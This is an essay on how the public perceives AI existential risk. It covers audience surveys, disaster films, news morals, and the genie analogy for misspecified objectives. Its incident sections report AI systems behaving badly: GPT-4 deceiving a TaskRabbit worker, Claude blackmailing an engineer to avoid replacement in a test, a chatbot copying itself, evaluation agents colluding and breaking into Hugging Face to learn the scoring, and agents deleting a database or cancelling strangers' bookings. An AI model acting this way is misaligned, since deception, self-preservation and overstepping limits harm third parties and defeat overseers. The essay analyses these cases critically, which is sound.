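*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a public lecture at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, including that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

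Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if nobody did much to restrain the companies developing it. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match the before and after surveys of 89 of them.

The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but the size of that rise partly reflects the answer format. People chose a range, and Kestin and Soares replaced each range with its midpoint, so the median could only jump from one midpoint to the next. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 chose the same range both times.

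The average hides a large difference between newcomers and people who knew the subject well:

| How much they had heard about the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

The one remaining person, who had heard nothing about the arguments before, also raised their estimate. The drop in the experts' estimates comes from only two people and could easily be chance.

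Before the event, people's estimates had no clear relation to how familiar they were with the arguments. Afterwards, less familiar people tended to give higher estimates. The obvious explanation is that newcomers heard strong arguments for the first time, while the others had already taken them into account. Experts may also have been better at judging the objections. But the researchers asked about familiarity only after the event, so some people who found it eye-opening may have decided that they had known little before.

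Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale compared with 0.3 for the whole sample. Kestin and Soares take the link between changed estimates and greater confidence as a sign that people really updated their beliefs. They may be right, but an hour with a confident speaker can make people feel surer without helping them understand the subject. Asking participants why a system trained to be helpful might acquire a different aim would have tested their understanding better.

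The two surveys were only about an hour apart, so little besides the event could have changed people's answers. It is less certain that people changed their minds. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous, and others may have reconsidered a difficult question. Forty people completed only the first survey, and if some of them left because they were unimpressed, the matched sample makes the event look more persuasive than it was.

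The audience was also far from typical. Before the event, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. People who attend an evening talk with such an alarming title may be unusually open to its message. Agreement rose only to 96% after the event, but it had little room to rise. The share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

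The Harvard audience's estimates rose even though Kestin raised objections, which is encouraging for campaigners. In AI Impacts' first poll, counter-arguments seemed to reverse the effect of the arguments. A commenter on that poll suggested following each counter-argument with a response. The Harvard audience heard something similar, since Soares could answer each objection. This is only a hint that such responses help, because the two audiences were so different.

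Soares had the most obvious interest in the result. He was the speaker, had co-written the book and was president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about extinction from AI. Kestin moderated the event, so both authors were evaluating their own work. They acknowledge most of these limitations, including self-selection and social pressure.

A still weaker design is to skip the first survey and ask people afterwards whether their views have changed. In a pilot study, Wilson had people read a three-minute article based on AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's analogy about a young businessperson. Afterwards, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. But people are poor judges of how a text has influenced them, as the experiments on crime metaphors showed.

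### Everyday harms or catastrophe first

Campaigners disagree about how to use this evidence. Trippenbach and colleagues want to begin with harms that people already feel. They argue that public anger about chatbots and children could lead to compulsory testing, independent audits and liability rules, which would also help prevent catastrophes. Their model is environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into one lasting agenda. They accept that this could fail, and that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots.

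That possibility worries people most concerned about catastrophe. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the AI safety community has long feared that everyday concerns would push existential risk out of legislation. The article suggests that these concerns could instead help introduce the subject. It quotes Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First, who says that people's focus on present problems "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. AlgorithmWatch expresses the opposite worry in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It takes long-term risks seriously, but thinks that too much attention to superintelligence weakens the governance of existing AI systems.

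Soares argues for directness in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. The essay argues that listeners pick up on social cues, so a speaker who seems ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone will get a worse reception than one who treats it as an obvious and serious threat. The MaxDiff survey could not test this claim about delivery, because respondents read the messages instead of hearing someone speak them. The Harvard event doesn't test it either, since nobody gave an apologetic version of the same talk for comparison.

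Some groups are already taking warnings of catastrophe to a wide audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that videos on the campaign group ControlAI's YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a YouTube creator received 1.6 million. A well-known presenter can evidently find an audience for the subject, but view counts are weak evidence of what viewers came to believe.

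Convincing people that AI is dangerous may not be enough to make it a priority for them. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not name AI as a top issue, while about 2% did both, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. Voters who expect extinction therefore seem hardly more likely than others to give AI priority. Some may think nothing can be done, and others may have given an answer they do not believe.

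These figures suggest starting with everyday harms if the goal is to make AI a higher priority, though the evidence for that approach is not strong either. Blue Rose Research found that AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other in the past year. The firm also pooled experiments on more than 1,000 political videos and found that populist ones about AI increased support for Democrats more than those on other topics. Its example promises a guaranteed job to anyone who loses theirs to AI. Such a video might win votes without building support for audits or safety tests.

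The Engagious script combines the two approaches, moving from present harms to the break-in, then to catastrophe and finally to specific rules. Engagious guessed before the first round that present harms should come first, and did not compare that order with any other. The guess is reasonable, but researchers could easily test it by randomly assigning people to hear the same passages in different orders, then asking which rules they support, how high they rank AI among other issues, and why they think the model broke out.

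## Films, news coverage and retold incidents

Outside experiments, people choose which films to watch, argue about them with friends, and often hear about real incidents third-hand. Studies of films and news in these conditions provide weaker evidence of cause and effect than experiments do, but they include the audience's choices and the public debate around a story.

### A nuclear war on television

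On 20 November 1983, the television network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the United States. About 100 million people watched it. According to Overpeck's *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'* (2012), campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons expected the film to win people over. Conservatives feared that it would cause panic and turn the public against nuclear deterrence.

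Both sides' predictions were wrong. Hotlines for distressed viewers received few calls, and a George Washington University poll found no change in support for a freeze. For *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, before and after the film. Views on nuclear war and weapons did not shift, but President Reagan, whose policies many campaigners hoped the film would discredit, gained support. ABC followed the film with an interview in which Reagan's Secretary of State presented deterrence as the way to prevent such a war, which may have helped him.

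Support for a freeze had little room to rise, since it had already reached eight in ten in some 1982 polls. Viewers also interpreted the film through their existing opinions. Overpeck describes two families that a news programme followed. The Levys, who favoured deterrence, dismissed the film as propaganda, while the Bartons, who wanted a freeze, hoped it would shake people out of complacency. The families agreed about the film's message, and neither changed its mind.

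*The Day After* may have affected people's feelings more than their support for policies. *Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. People came to think they were less likely to survive a nuclear war and that their own political actions could do less to prevent one. Even so, they became more likely to say they would join activities against nuclear war, especially if they had watched the film. This does not fully fit the evidence that frightening messages work better when they tell people they can act.

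Many of these changes also appeared among people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak think the widely publicized controversy contributed to the film's impact. If so, non-viewers are a poor control group, because the debate reached them too. Steyaert's small study of students, *When Imagination Defies Television* (1985), had a similar problem. Non-viewers became more favourable to nuclear warfare while viewers did not, possibly because the discussion around the film led non-viewers to think about nuclear war less negatively than the film itself would have.

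### A climate disaster at the cinema

In the 2004 film *The Day After Tomorrow*, an Atlantic current collapses and the northern hemisphere freezes within days. Leiserowitz, in an article named after the film, describes three national surveys of Americans, taken one week before the release, three weeks after it and four months after it. Of those who had seen the film, 83% said they were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who had not. Viewers were also more likely to believe that warming could shut down the Gulf Stream or bring on a new ice age, as it does in the film.

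Leiserowitz concludes that the film changed beliefs, policy preferences and even voting intentions. The differences remained after he adjusted for politics and demographics, but he could not adjust for anything the survey did not measure. People who already worried about the climate may have been more eager to see it. Big Think reports that *Fahrenheit 9/11* and *The Passion of the Christ* attracted mostly like-minded audiences, who left with their beliefs reinforced.

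This film may have had a more mixed audience. Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, questioned 301 people at a cinema in Norwich, England, before and after they saw it. About three quarters had come because they liked the trailer, and only 5% mentioned an interest in films about the climate or the environment. But the viewers as a group were already very concerned about climate change, averaging 4.20 on a scale from 1 to 5.

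After the film, concern rose to 4.39, an increase of about 0.2 standard deviations. But people's average expectation of climate change in their own lifetimes fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on a scale from 1 to 8. *Double Impact* (Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Polenz, 2004) reports a similar result among 1,118 cinema visitors in six German cities. The film made them more willing to act, but also made them think climate change was less probable.

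The film plausibly made climate change more frightening but also made it look like science fiction, which would explain why viewers worried about it more while considering it less likely. One person in Norwich complained that "you didn't know exactly where the truth ended and Hollywood started". Viewers also became more worried about radioactive waste and the loss of species, which the film wasn't about, so some of the extra concern was probably a general unease about the environment.

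Neither study had a control group, so part of the change may have come from answering the same questions twice. Lowe and colleagues also held discussions with 11 of the viewers a month later. One said that "the feelings fade" as daily life resumes. Others had started recycling more, although recycling does little to protect ocean currents.

A film about a machine revolt could make people more anxious about AI but less likely to expect trouble from it soon, like the students in Budapest who thought the events in films were at least a century away.

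Researchers face the same difficulties in measuring the effects of *The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary, and *AI 2027*, a scenario published online in 2025. People who choose a documentary about AI are probably more interested in the subject than people who choose a disaster film for its trailer. Researchers would therefore learn little about the documentary's effect by comparing its audience with everyone else. They would learn more by paying randomly chosen people to watch the documentary or read the scenario.

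### Killer robots and a helpful one

Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves, often call them "killer robots". Their opponents accuse them of exploiting fears from films. In 2018, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, and they summarize the results on Good Authority. Calling the weapons "killer robots" did not make people more opposed to them. First asking people which science fiction films they had seen did not make them more opposed either, on average.

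People who had seen many such films were more opposed to the weapons, particularly when they were asked about the films first. Young and Carpenter conclude that most Americans oppose the weapons because of the weapons themselves, not because of the films. Their experiment only partly supports this, because it tested a phrase and a reminder, and neither can undo what someone has absorbed from decades of films.

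In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch a whole film, either *Robot and Frank*, in which a robot looks after an ageing jewel thief, or one with no robots. Those who watched *Robot and Frank* said they had a clearer idea of how robots could help elderly people, by a full point on a five-point scale. The difference was almost as large about two weeks later. The study did not detect that they were more willing to use such a robot, but with so few participants it could have missed a moderate effect.

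The lasting change was in how clear people thought their ideas were. Appel and colleagues asked people whether they agreed with statements such as "I could name several chores in which service robots could support elderly people", but did not ask them to name the chores. If a film about a vengeful machine works the same way, people may come away confident that they know how AI goes wrong, and could remain confident after their fright has faded.

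How much information people take from fiction may depend on its setting. Appel and colleagues cite experiments by Rapp and colleagues, who found that people used information from fantasy stories to answer questions about the real world, but less often than information from stories in ordinary settings. A story about a murderous computer on a spaceship may therefore mislead fewer people than a realistic thriller about a software firm.

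### Science fiction fans who like AI

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) found in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* that how often Americans watched science fiction predicted neither their support for AI nor how that support changed. They surveyed 1,936 people in March 2020 and questioned 1,205 of them again that autumn. If films about dangerous machines turned people against AI, we would expect keen viewers of science fiction to be less supportive of it.

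The average obscures two opposite patterns. Among people who regularly followed technology news, science fiction fans supported AI more than people who didn't watch science fiction, at 2.89 compared with 2.30 on a scale from 0 to 4. But fans who often talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues supported AI less than fans who never did, at 1.77 compared with 2.65.

Brewer and colleagues suggest that news coverage, which was mostly favourable at the time, reinforced science fiction's images of friendly machines, while people in conversation dwelt on the menacing ones because they are more dramatic. This is a reasonable guess, but the researchers did not record what anyone read or talked about. The two patterns, together with a third, similar one for news and conversation, also explained less than one percentage point of the variation in attitudes.

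The researchers also asked what first came to mind when people thought about AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction, most often the *Terminator* films. Those who did were no less supportive of AI than the rest.

### The morals of news stories

Brewer and colleagues examined American news stories about AI from 2020 and found that 55% presented it as a source of progress and 33% as a danger that might get out of control. The public leaned the other way. Only 9% of people mentioned progress, while 13% mentioned such dangers, so people evidently do not just repeat the balance of the coverage.

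*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compares American and Canadian news with news from China, India and the Middle East. It uses 12,924 articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organizations. Of these, 8,924 were about AI and the other 4,000 were for comparison. Piper and Pearman had two language models state the moral of each article in a sentence, reduce it to keywords, and judge whether the article was positive, neutral or negative.

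North American articles about AI more often had morals about risk, greed, exploitation and bias, and less often about progress or cooperation. They were 15.1 percentage points more likely than articles from other regions to carry a cautionary moral. But North American news is gloomier in general, as the estimated shares of negative articles show:

| Region | Articles about AI | Other articles |
|---|---|---|
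| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| China, India and the Middle East | 12.8% to 14.7% | 14.9% to 24.5% |

North American journalists were less negative about AI than about other subjects. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for how negative each article was, the gap in cautionary morals shrank to 5.0 points. Most of the extra caution therefore seems to come from a general habit of negative reporting rather than particular alarm about AI.

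The two language models often disagreed about which keywords were most common, though human raters found most of the keywords at least moderately relevant. A cautionary moral may also have nothing to do with misalignment. If the moral is "greed", for instance, a reader may blame the company's motives and conclude that an honest company could easily control its AI systems. The articles also predate the best-known incidents of 2025 and 2026.

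### The hired CAPTCHA solver

In autumn 2024, the historian Yuval Noah Harari went on an American talk show and told a story about GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the year before. As Harari told it, OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 could solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. GPT-4 could not, so it went to TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, and asked a worker to solve it. When the worker asked if it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker helped. Harari concluded that AI could already manipulate people.

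The test was real, but GPT-4 did not come up with the plan. *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, an April 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, compares the story with transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test. The researchers had told GPT-4 to hire a human and had given it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a credit card. They also dealt with the website for it and reminded it of its task when it lost track.

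Harari's version closely matched OpenAI's own. The GPT-4 system card, OpenAI's description of the model's training, tests and failures, left out these instructions and the human help, so anyone who relied on it could not have known about them.

Without those details, people may believe that an AI system that meets an obstacle will think, unprompted, of recruiting a human. The true story is narrower but not entirely reassuring, because GPT-4 did make up the vision impairment. Quanta Magazine explains that language models produce likely text, and that the internet is full of complaints about CAPTCHAs from people with poor sight. But a system that produces likely text can still produce a plan to deceive someone. OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-4, when prompted to reason aloud, wrote that it should hide being a robot and invent an excuse.

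Such a story is also hard to correct. Quanta Magazine had to amend its own essay because an earlier version misdescribed how the humans had guided GPT-4.

### The blackmail test

In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company. Claude had access to emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers also asked it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead, and did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said the new system shared its values.

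Someone who hears only that an AI blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down may not realize that the engineer was fictional. They may also think that blackmail was the first choice of the AI, Anthropic's Claude, when the testers had deliberately left it no other way to avoid replacement. Anthropic reported that when Claude had the option, it strongly preferred acceptable methods, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge.

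The missing conditions do not make the result meaningless, because nobody had told Claude to blackmail anyone. In a follow-up that Anthropic published in June 2025, Claude blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and in 7% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. Some critics say that a model in such a test is just playing a part in an obvious drama, but if Claude blackmailed people only because it recognized a test, one would expect the higher rate in the runs where it wrote that it was being tested. This evidence is limited, because what a model writes may not show what drives it.

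A similar story has an even less certain origin. In July 2025, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in London that a chatbot had copied itself to another server after learning that researchers would replace it. Hinton said this showed that the chatbot did not want to be shut down. In response, Quanta Magazine cited transcripts from Apollo Research in which testers told a chatbot to achieve its goal "at all cost" and gave it an email explaining how it could copy itself. But Hinton told the magazine that his remarks came from a paragraph in Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, so he and the magazine may have been describing different tests.

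### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed to do so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

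People who retell the incident tend to say only that an AI model escaped from a test and attacked a company. This is roughly true, but it reduces hundreds of agents to one model and leaves out the scoring. Listeners can easily conclude that the model wanted its freedom or meant to do harm, and the story reminded some people in the Engagious dial test of *The Terminator*. On METR's account, the agents were more like the one that edited the tests, since both cases seem to have involved an interest in the score.

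Someone who wants to play down the incident can mislead people just as easily by saying that it happened during a test. That is accurate, but it leaves out that Hugging Face was a real company outside the test.

### The case against frightening stories

Besides objecting to missing details, the Quanta Magazine essay argues that people fear machines that want things, and that today's language models want nothing. It relies partly on Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist who thinks that a system can care about its survival only if it has to keep itself going, as a living cell does. A chatbot doesn't fall apart if it says the wrong thing, so on this view it has no stake in what happens to it.

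Hinton disagrees. He told the magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself intermediate goals will realize that it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks this misunderstands intelligence. A person fetching someone a cup of coffee does not first try to gather all the world's resources and make sure that nobody can stop them. This example shows that not every capable agent behaves this way, but people also have many other aims and a sense of proportion, and it is uncertain how far AI systems share these.

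The essay concludes that there is no reason to fear AI systems developing a will to live and then tricking or destroying people, unless someone tells them to. Even if that is right, the systems may still be unsafe. Mitchell tells the magazine that AI systems with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic damage "even if they're just role-playing".

The break-in at Hugging Face, three months after the essay appeared, is a stronger example of this point. It harmed a real outside company, so nobody can dismiss it as an improvised scene with entirely invented characters. It also isn't evidence of a survival instinct, since the agents seem to have been pursuing higher scores.

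The essay also suggests that companies publish alarming tests because such tests are good advertising. Fear may well make a product look powerful, but the essay offers no direct evidence of the companies' motives. Alarming incidents can also be expensive. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November 2026.

### American opinion in late 2026

Americans had become more worried about AI by the time of these events. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that recruited people at random, which is more reliable than letting anyone sign up. In all five, more people were negative than positive about AI. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021.

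In a Quinnipiac University poll from September 2026, 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published the same month, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and want to slow AI development but not stop it. These answers sound like concern about misalignment, but as in the German survey, they do not show what people were picturing.

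The break-in cannot explain the change Pew found, because Pew carried out its 2026 survey in late June, before the break-in happened. The Quinnipiac poll came afterwards, but Roser gives no earlier answers to the same question, so it is impossible to tell whether the break-in raised concern. The Pew trend is also slightly uncertain, because the 2021 question included a definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs".

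Other developments between 2021 and 2026 could also have changed opinions. ChatGPT came out, hundreds of millions of people started using chatbots, and many began to fear for their jobs. Thousands of less famous news reports could have had an effect too.

Powell notes in a master's thesis that Americans' expectations of nuclear war peaked in 1982 and were already falling when the film *The Day After* appeared in 1983. Someone who looked only at polls from 1982 and 1984 might have wrongly concluded from the decline that the film had calmed the public.

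Researchers can survey people the week before a film comes out, but not the week before an unexpected break-in. The best substitute is to ask the same questions every month, as Cheng and colleagues did with metaphors, so that they always have answers from shortly before an incident. Even then, other news from the same month could explain a change, and people who missed the original reports may have heard about the incident from friends.

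## The genie analogy tested against how AI systems misbehave

People who retell an AI incident often fit it to a story they already know, such as *The Terminator* or the genie that takes wishes too literally. Writers on AI have used the genie, King Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice for more than sixty years, but have not always meant the same thing by them. The genie comparison works well for an agent that finds an unwanted shortcut, but badly for one that can state what the user wanted and still does something else.

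### From the sorcerer's apprentice to King Midas

In December 1959, the mathematician Norbert Wiener told a scientific meeting in Chicago that machines able to learn could be both effective and dangerous. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), the published version of the lecture, retells several tales in which magic is "literal-minded". The sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to carry water and almost drowns because he cannot stop it. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes on a talisman for £200. Soon afterwards, an official tells him that factory machinery has killed his son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation.

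Wiener also gave two examples without magic. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on war games to fight a push-button war could win on points and destroy the country it was meant to defend, if the game's rules did not match what the country wanted. The second example is close to reward hacking, because the machine learns from a score that omits what matters most.

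Wiener saw speed as a large part of the danger, because a fast machine, unlike a slow one, may finish its work before people notice anything wrong and can correct it. If nobody can step in, he wrote, the machine's purpose had better be what we "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

In one of Wiener's tales, from the *Arabian Nights*, a fisherman frees a genie from its prison and finds that it has vowed to kill him. The tale doesn't fit Wiener's others, because this genie is murderous rather than literal-minded, and in his retelling the fisherman never makes a wish. The word "genie" can therefore suggest hostility as easily as literal obedience. It can also just suggest great power, which is what most people who chose it as a metaphor for AI in Cheng and colleagues' study seemed to have in mind.

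The computer scientist Stuart Russell later explained the problem mathematically in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He argued that when a system controls *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result.

For example, suppose delivery-planning software is scored only on how quickly the parcels arrive. Because the score ignores fuel use and danger to cyclists, the best-scoring plan has the van driving as fast as it can, however much fuel that burns and however much danger it creates. The software can produce this plan without any hostility toward cyclists, since its score gives no credit for slowing down for them.

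Russell used the stories of the genie, the apprentice and King Midas to warn that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then could not eat. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* reprints the passage along with a separate warning that a capable system will try to preserve itself and acquire resources so that it can complete its task. The Midas story does not illustrate this second warning, because the gold does not act to preserve itself or acquire resources.

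Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want, rather than wording our wishes better. Wladawsky-Berger (2022) quotes his remark that "our third wish is always to undo the first two wishes", because people cannot specify their preferences completely. Russell told the Future of Life Institute that a machine should treat what we ask for as evidence of what we want, and should learn more by watching what we do. In a later essay, he argued that a machine uncertain about its true objective would be more deferential and easier to control. Such a machine might have asked Midas whether he wanted his food to turn to gold.

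### The mother in the burning building

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) contains the most detailed version of the analogy. The reader is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, with their elderly mother trapped inside and nobody else within earshot. The reader has an Outcome Pump, a device with a tiny time machine that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. Someone who sets it to "heads" and tosses a coin will always see heads. The pump has no mind and cannot break the laws of physics.

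The user can also favour some outcomes over others by giving each one its own probability of a reset. The chance of ending up with a particular outcome is then proportional to:

natural probability × (1 − reset probability)

In Yudkowsky's example, the reset probability is 99% for heads and 1% for tails. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 for heads and 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 for tails, so tails becomes 99 times as likely as heads.

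The user holds up a photograph of their mother so that the pump's scanners can find her, then sets the reset probability to fall as she gets farther from the centre of the building. The user also shouts "Get my mother out of the building!", but only for luck, because the pump does not understand English. The gas main explodes, and the blast throws her body away from the building.

An example with invented numbers shows why the pump would produce an explosion. Suppose a firefighter has a 1 in 100 chance of carrying her out to the pavement, and the gas main has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exploding. The explosion throws her much farther, so the user's settings give it a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping a reset, compared with 1 in 1,000,000 for the rescue. Multiplying the two chances for each outcome gives 1 in 10 million for the explosion and 1 in 100 million for the rescue, so the explosion is now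 ten times more likely than the rescue, although it was a hundred times less likely at the start.

The pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and it will almost certainly reset any future in which the user presses it. This should steer the pump away from outcomes that would horrify the user. But a future in which the user dies before reaching the button also avoids the reset, and a burning beam falls on the user before they can press it. The example shows why "just switch it off", an objection that Rethink Priorities heard from one respondent, may not be a complete answer. A system that selects outcomes by score can favour those in which nobody reaches the switch, even if it has no desire to survive.

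Adding conditions to a wish to get one's mother out of a burning building does not help much. If the wisher forbids explosions, the mother could fall from an upper window and break her neck. A longer wish could also forbid collapsing walls, or leaving her inside until the fire is out and someone carries out her body, but the wisher would have to think of every such disaster in advance. The wisher also wants her to be unhurt and not terrified, and would prefer that the family dog survive. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A safe genie would have to share the wisher's values, which would make wording a wish unnecessary.

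In this example, the wish is a number, the mother's distance from a point, which stands in for her safety. It therefore resembles a badly chosen training score more than a badly phrased request. The user's words had no effect on the pump, so a reader who concludes that the user should have spoken more clearly has misunderstood the example.

The pump also searches far more widely than today's AI systems. It considers every physically possible future, whereas language models learn from human writing and usually propose solutions that a person might. Yudkowsky's conclusion that no wish is safe is about very powerful systems, and it would poorly predict what happens when someone asks a chatbot to plan a holiday.

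### Whether the genie understands the wish

A chatbot asked how to get a person out of a burning building will advise calling the fire brigade. Many people therefore think that language models have made the genie analogy obsolete. The resulting dispute is partly about what the analogy was meant to show.

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) addressed a similar objection in a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) quotes passages in which Bensinger says that programmers set a system's goal at the beginning, when they do not fully understand human values. The system may later become intelligent enough to work out what they meant, but it will still act on the goal they wrote. The programmers cannot solve this by telling it to adopt better values once it is clever enough, because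 they would first have to define "better values" in code.

*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* applies the same idea to a system whose goal is to make humans happy. The system puts everyone on a dopamine drip. It understands people's protests and knows that its programmers now regard the goal as a mistake, but it continues because nobody programmed it to want what its programmers want.

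Barnett accepts that MIRI never expected AI systems to be unable to understand human values. He makes a narrower challenge, dividing the problem into writing down a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones and getting an AI system to pursue that function. He argues that MIRI's researchers thought both would be hard, but that GPT-4 made the first look much easier because it can tell people fairly reliably which outcomes are good. GPT-4 also generally did what he intended rather than what he literally said.

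Barnett cites a 2017 talk by Nate Soares as evidence of what MIRI had expected. Soares discussed Disney's *Fantasia* version of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse has a broom fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett did not expect AI systems in the near future to fail dramatically at such a task. Bensinger, whom Barnett also quotes, has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language so well so early.

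In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the top of the 2007 essay, complaining that people were misrepresenting it. He wrote that the essay was about how much information it takes to describe what people value, which matters for what an AI system would have to *want*, not for what it could understand. He also pointed out that the Outcome Pump is not an AI. The text supports him, since a device that cannot process English is a strange way to argue that machines will misunderstand English. But it is easy to see why readers thought the essay argued this, because most people know genies from tales in which the wording of the wish causes the trouble.

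Barnett and Yudkowsky can both be right about a lot, because a system may judge outcomes well when asked but pursue something else when it acts. Developers could use good judgement in one model to correct the behaviour of another, by having the first score the second's work during training. This would probably be better than a crude score, but the model being trained could still learn to produce work that only looks good to the judge, as some systems trained on human feedback have done.

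The genie in this dispute could be one that has to be told what we mean, or one that already knows but acts on a different goal, so that telling it again achieves little. A writer who just says "AI is like a genie" doesn't tell a general audience which one to imagine.

### Two kinds of genie and a proposed score

The fullest recent defence of the genie analogy is *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026), by the computer scientist Barath Raghavan and the security expert Bruce Schneier. The paper describes three incidents from that year. An agent doing a routine task deleted a company's database and all its backups. Another agent got someone into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. The third incident is the break-in at Hugging Face. Raghavan and Schneier argue that each system completed its task in a way that went against what the people in charge intended.

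*Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) proposes measuring the gap between what a user asked for and what the AI system did, judged by what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. The name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, which measures income inequality.

The proposal covers two kinds of genie. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who granted Midas's wish, takes a request literally and delivers the wrong thing. If asked to get coffee, it might buy a coffee plantation. A "golem" genie, named after the clay guardian of Jewish legend, delivers the right thing but causes harm in the process. The agent that booked the gym class is a golem, because it got the user the intended place but made strangers lose theirs. Raghavan and Schneier note that one botched task can involve both.

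To measure this, researchers would give agents real tools in a sealed copy of a real system and include tempting shortcuts that a reasonable person would reject. Some tasks would be impossible to complete honestly. They would also vary the software around the model that controls which tools it can use and how freely it can act, to see which limits prevent misbehavior. An agent could not earn a perfect score by refusing to work or by asking the user too many questions.

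Raghavan and Schneier want to weight each failure by the harm it would cause. Suppose one agent fails 10 times in 100 tasks and each failure has a weight of 1, for a total of 10. Another fails twice, but both times it deletes a customer's records, with a weight of 50 each, for a total of 100. A simple count would rank the second agent as safer, although it does ten times as much harm. The result depends heavily on who chooses the weights, and Raghavan and Schneier do not yet offer a formula.

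The coefficient could be useful to regulators and customers, but it does not show why a system misbehaves. An agent that misread the request, one whose training rewarded shortcuts and one that had learned a different aim could all get the same score. Raghavan and Schneier also describe genie behaviour as a case where "the AI is trying to comply", which is a claim about the cause that a measure of behaviour alone cannot confirm.

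### What matches and what does not

Gentner's theory of analogy suggests matching parts of the story to parts of the AI system, then checking whether those parts are related in the same way in both.

| Part of the story | Counterpart in AI | What fits | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisher | The user | Users do get results that they regret | The story has no developer, who trained the system before the user arrived |
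| Wish | The user's request, or the score used in training | Both describe what people want incompletely | A wish is one sentence, while training repeats its score over many attempts and shapes the system |
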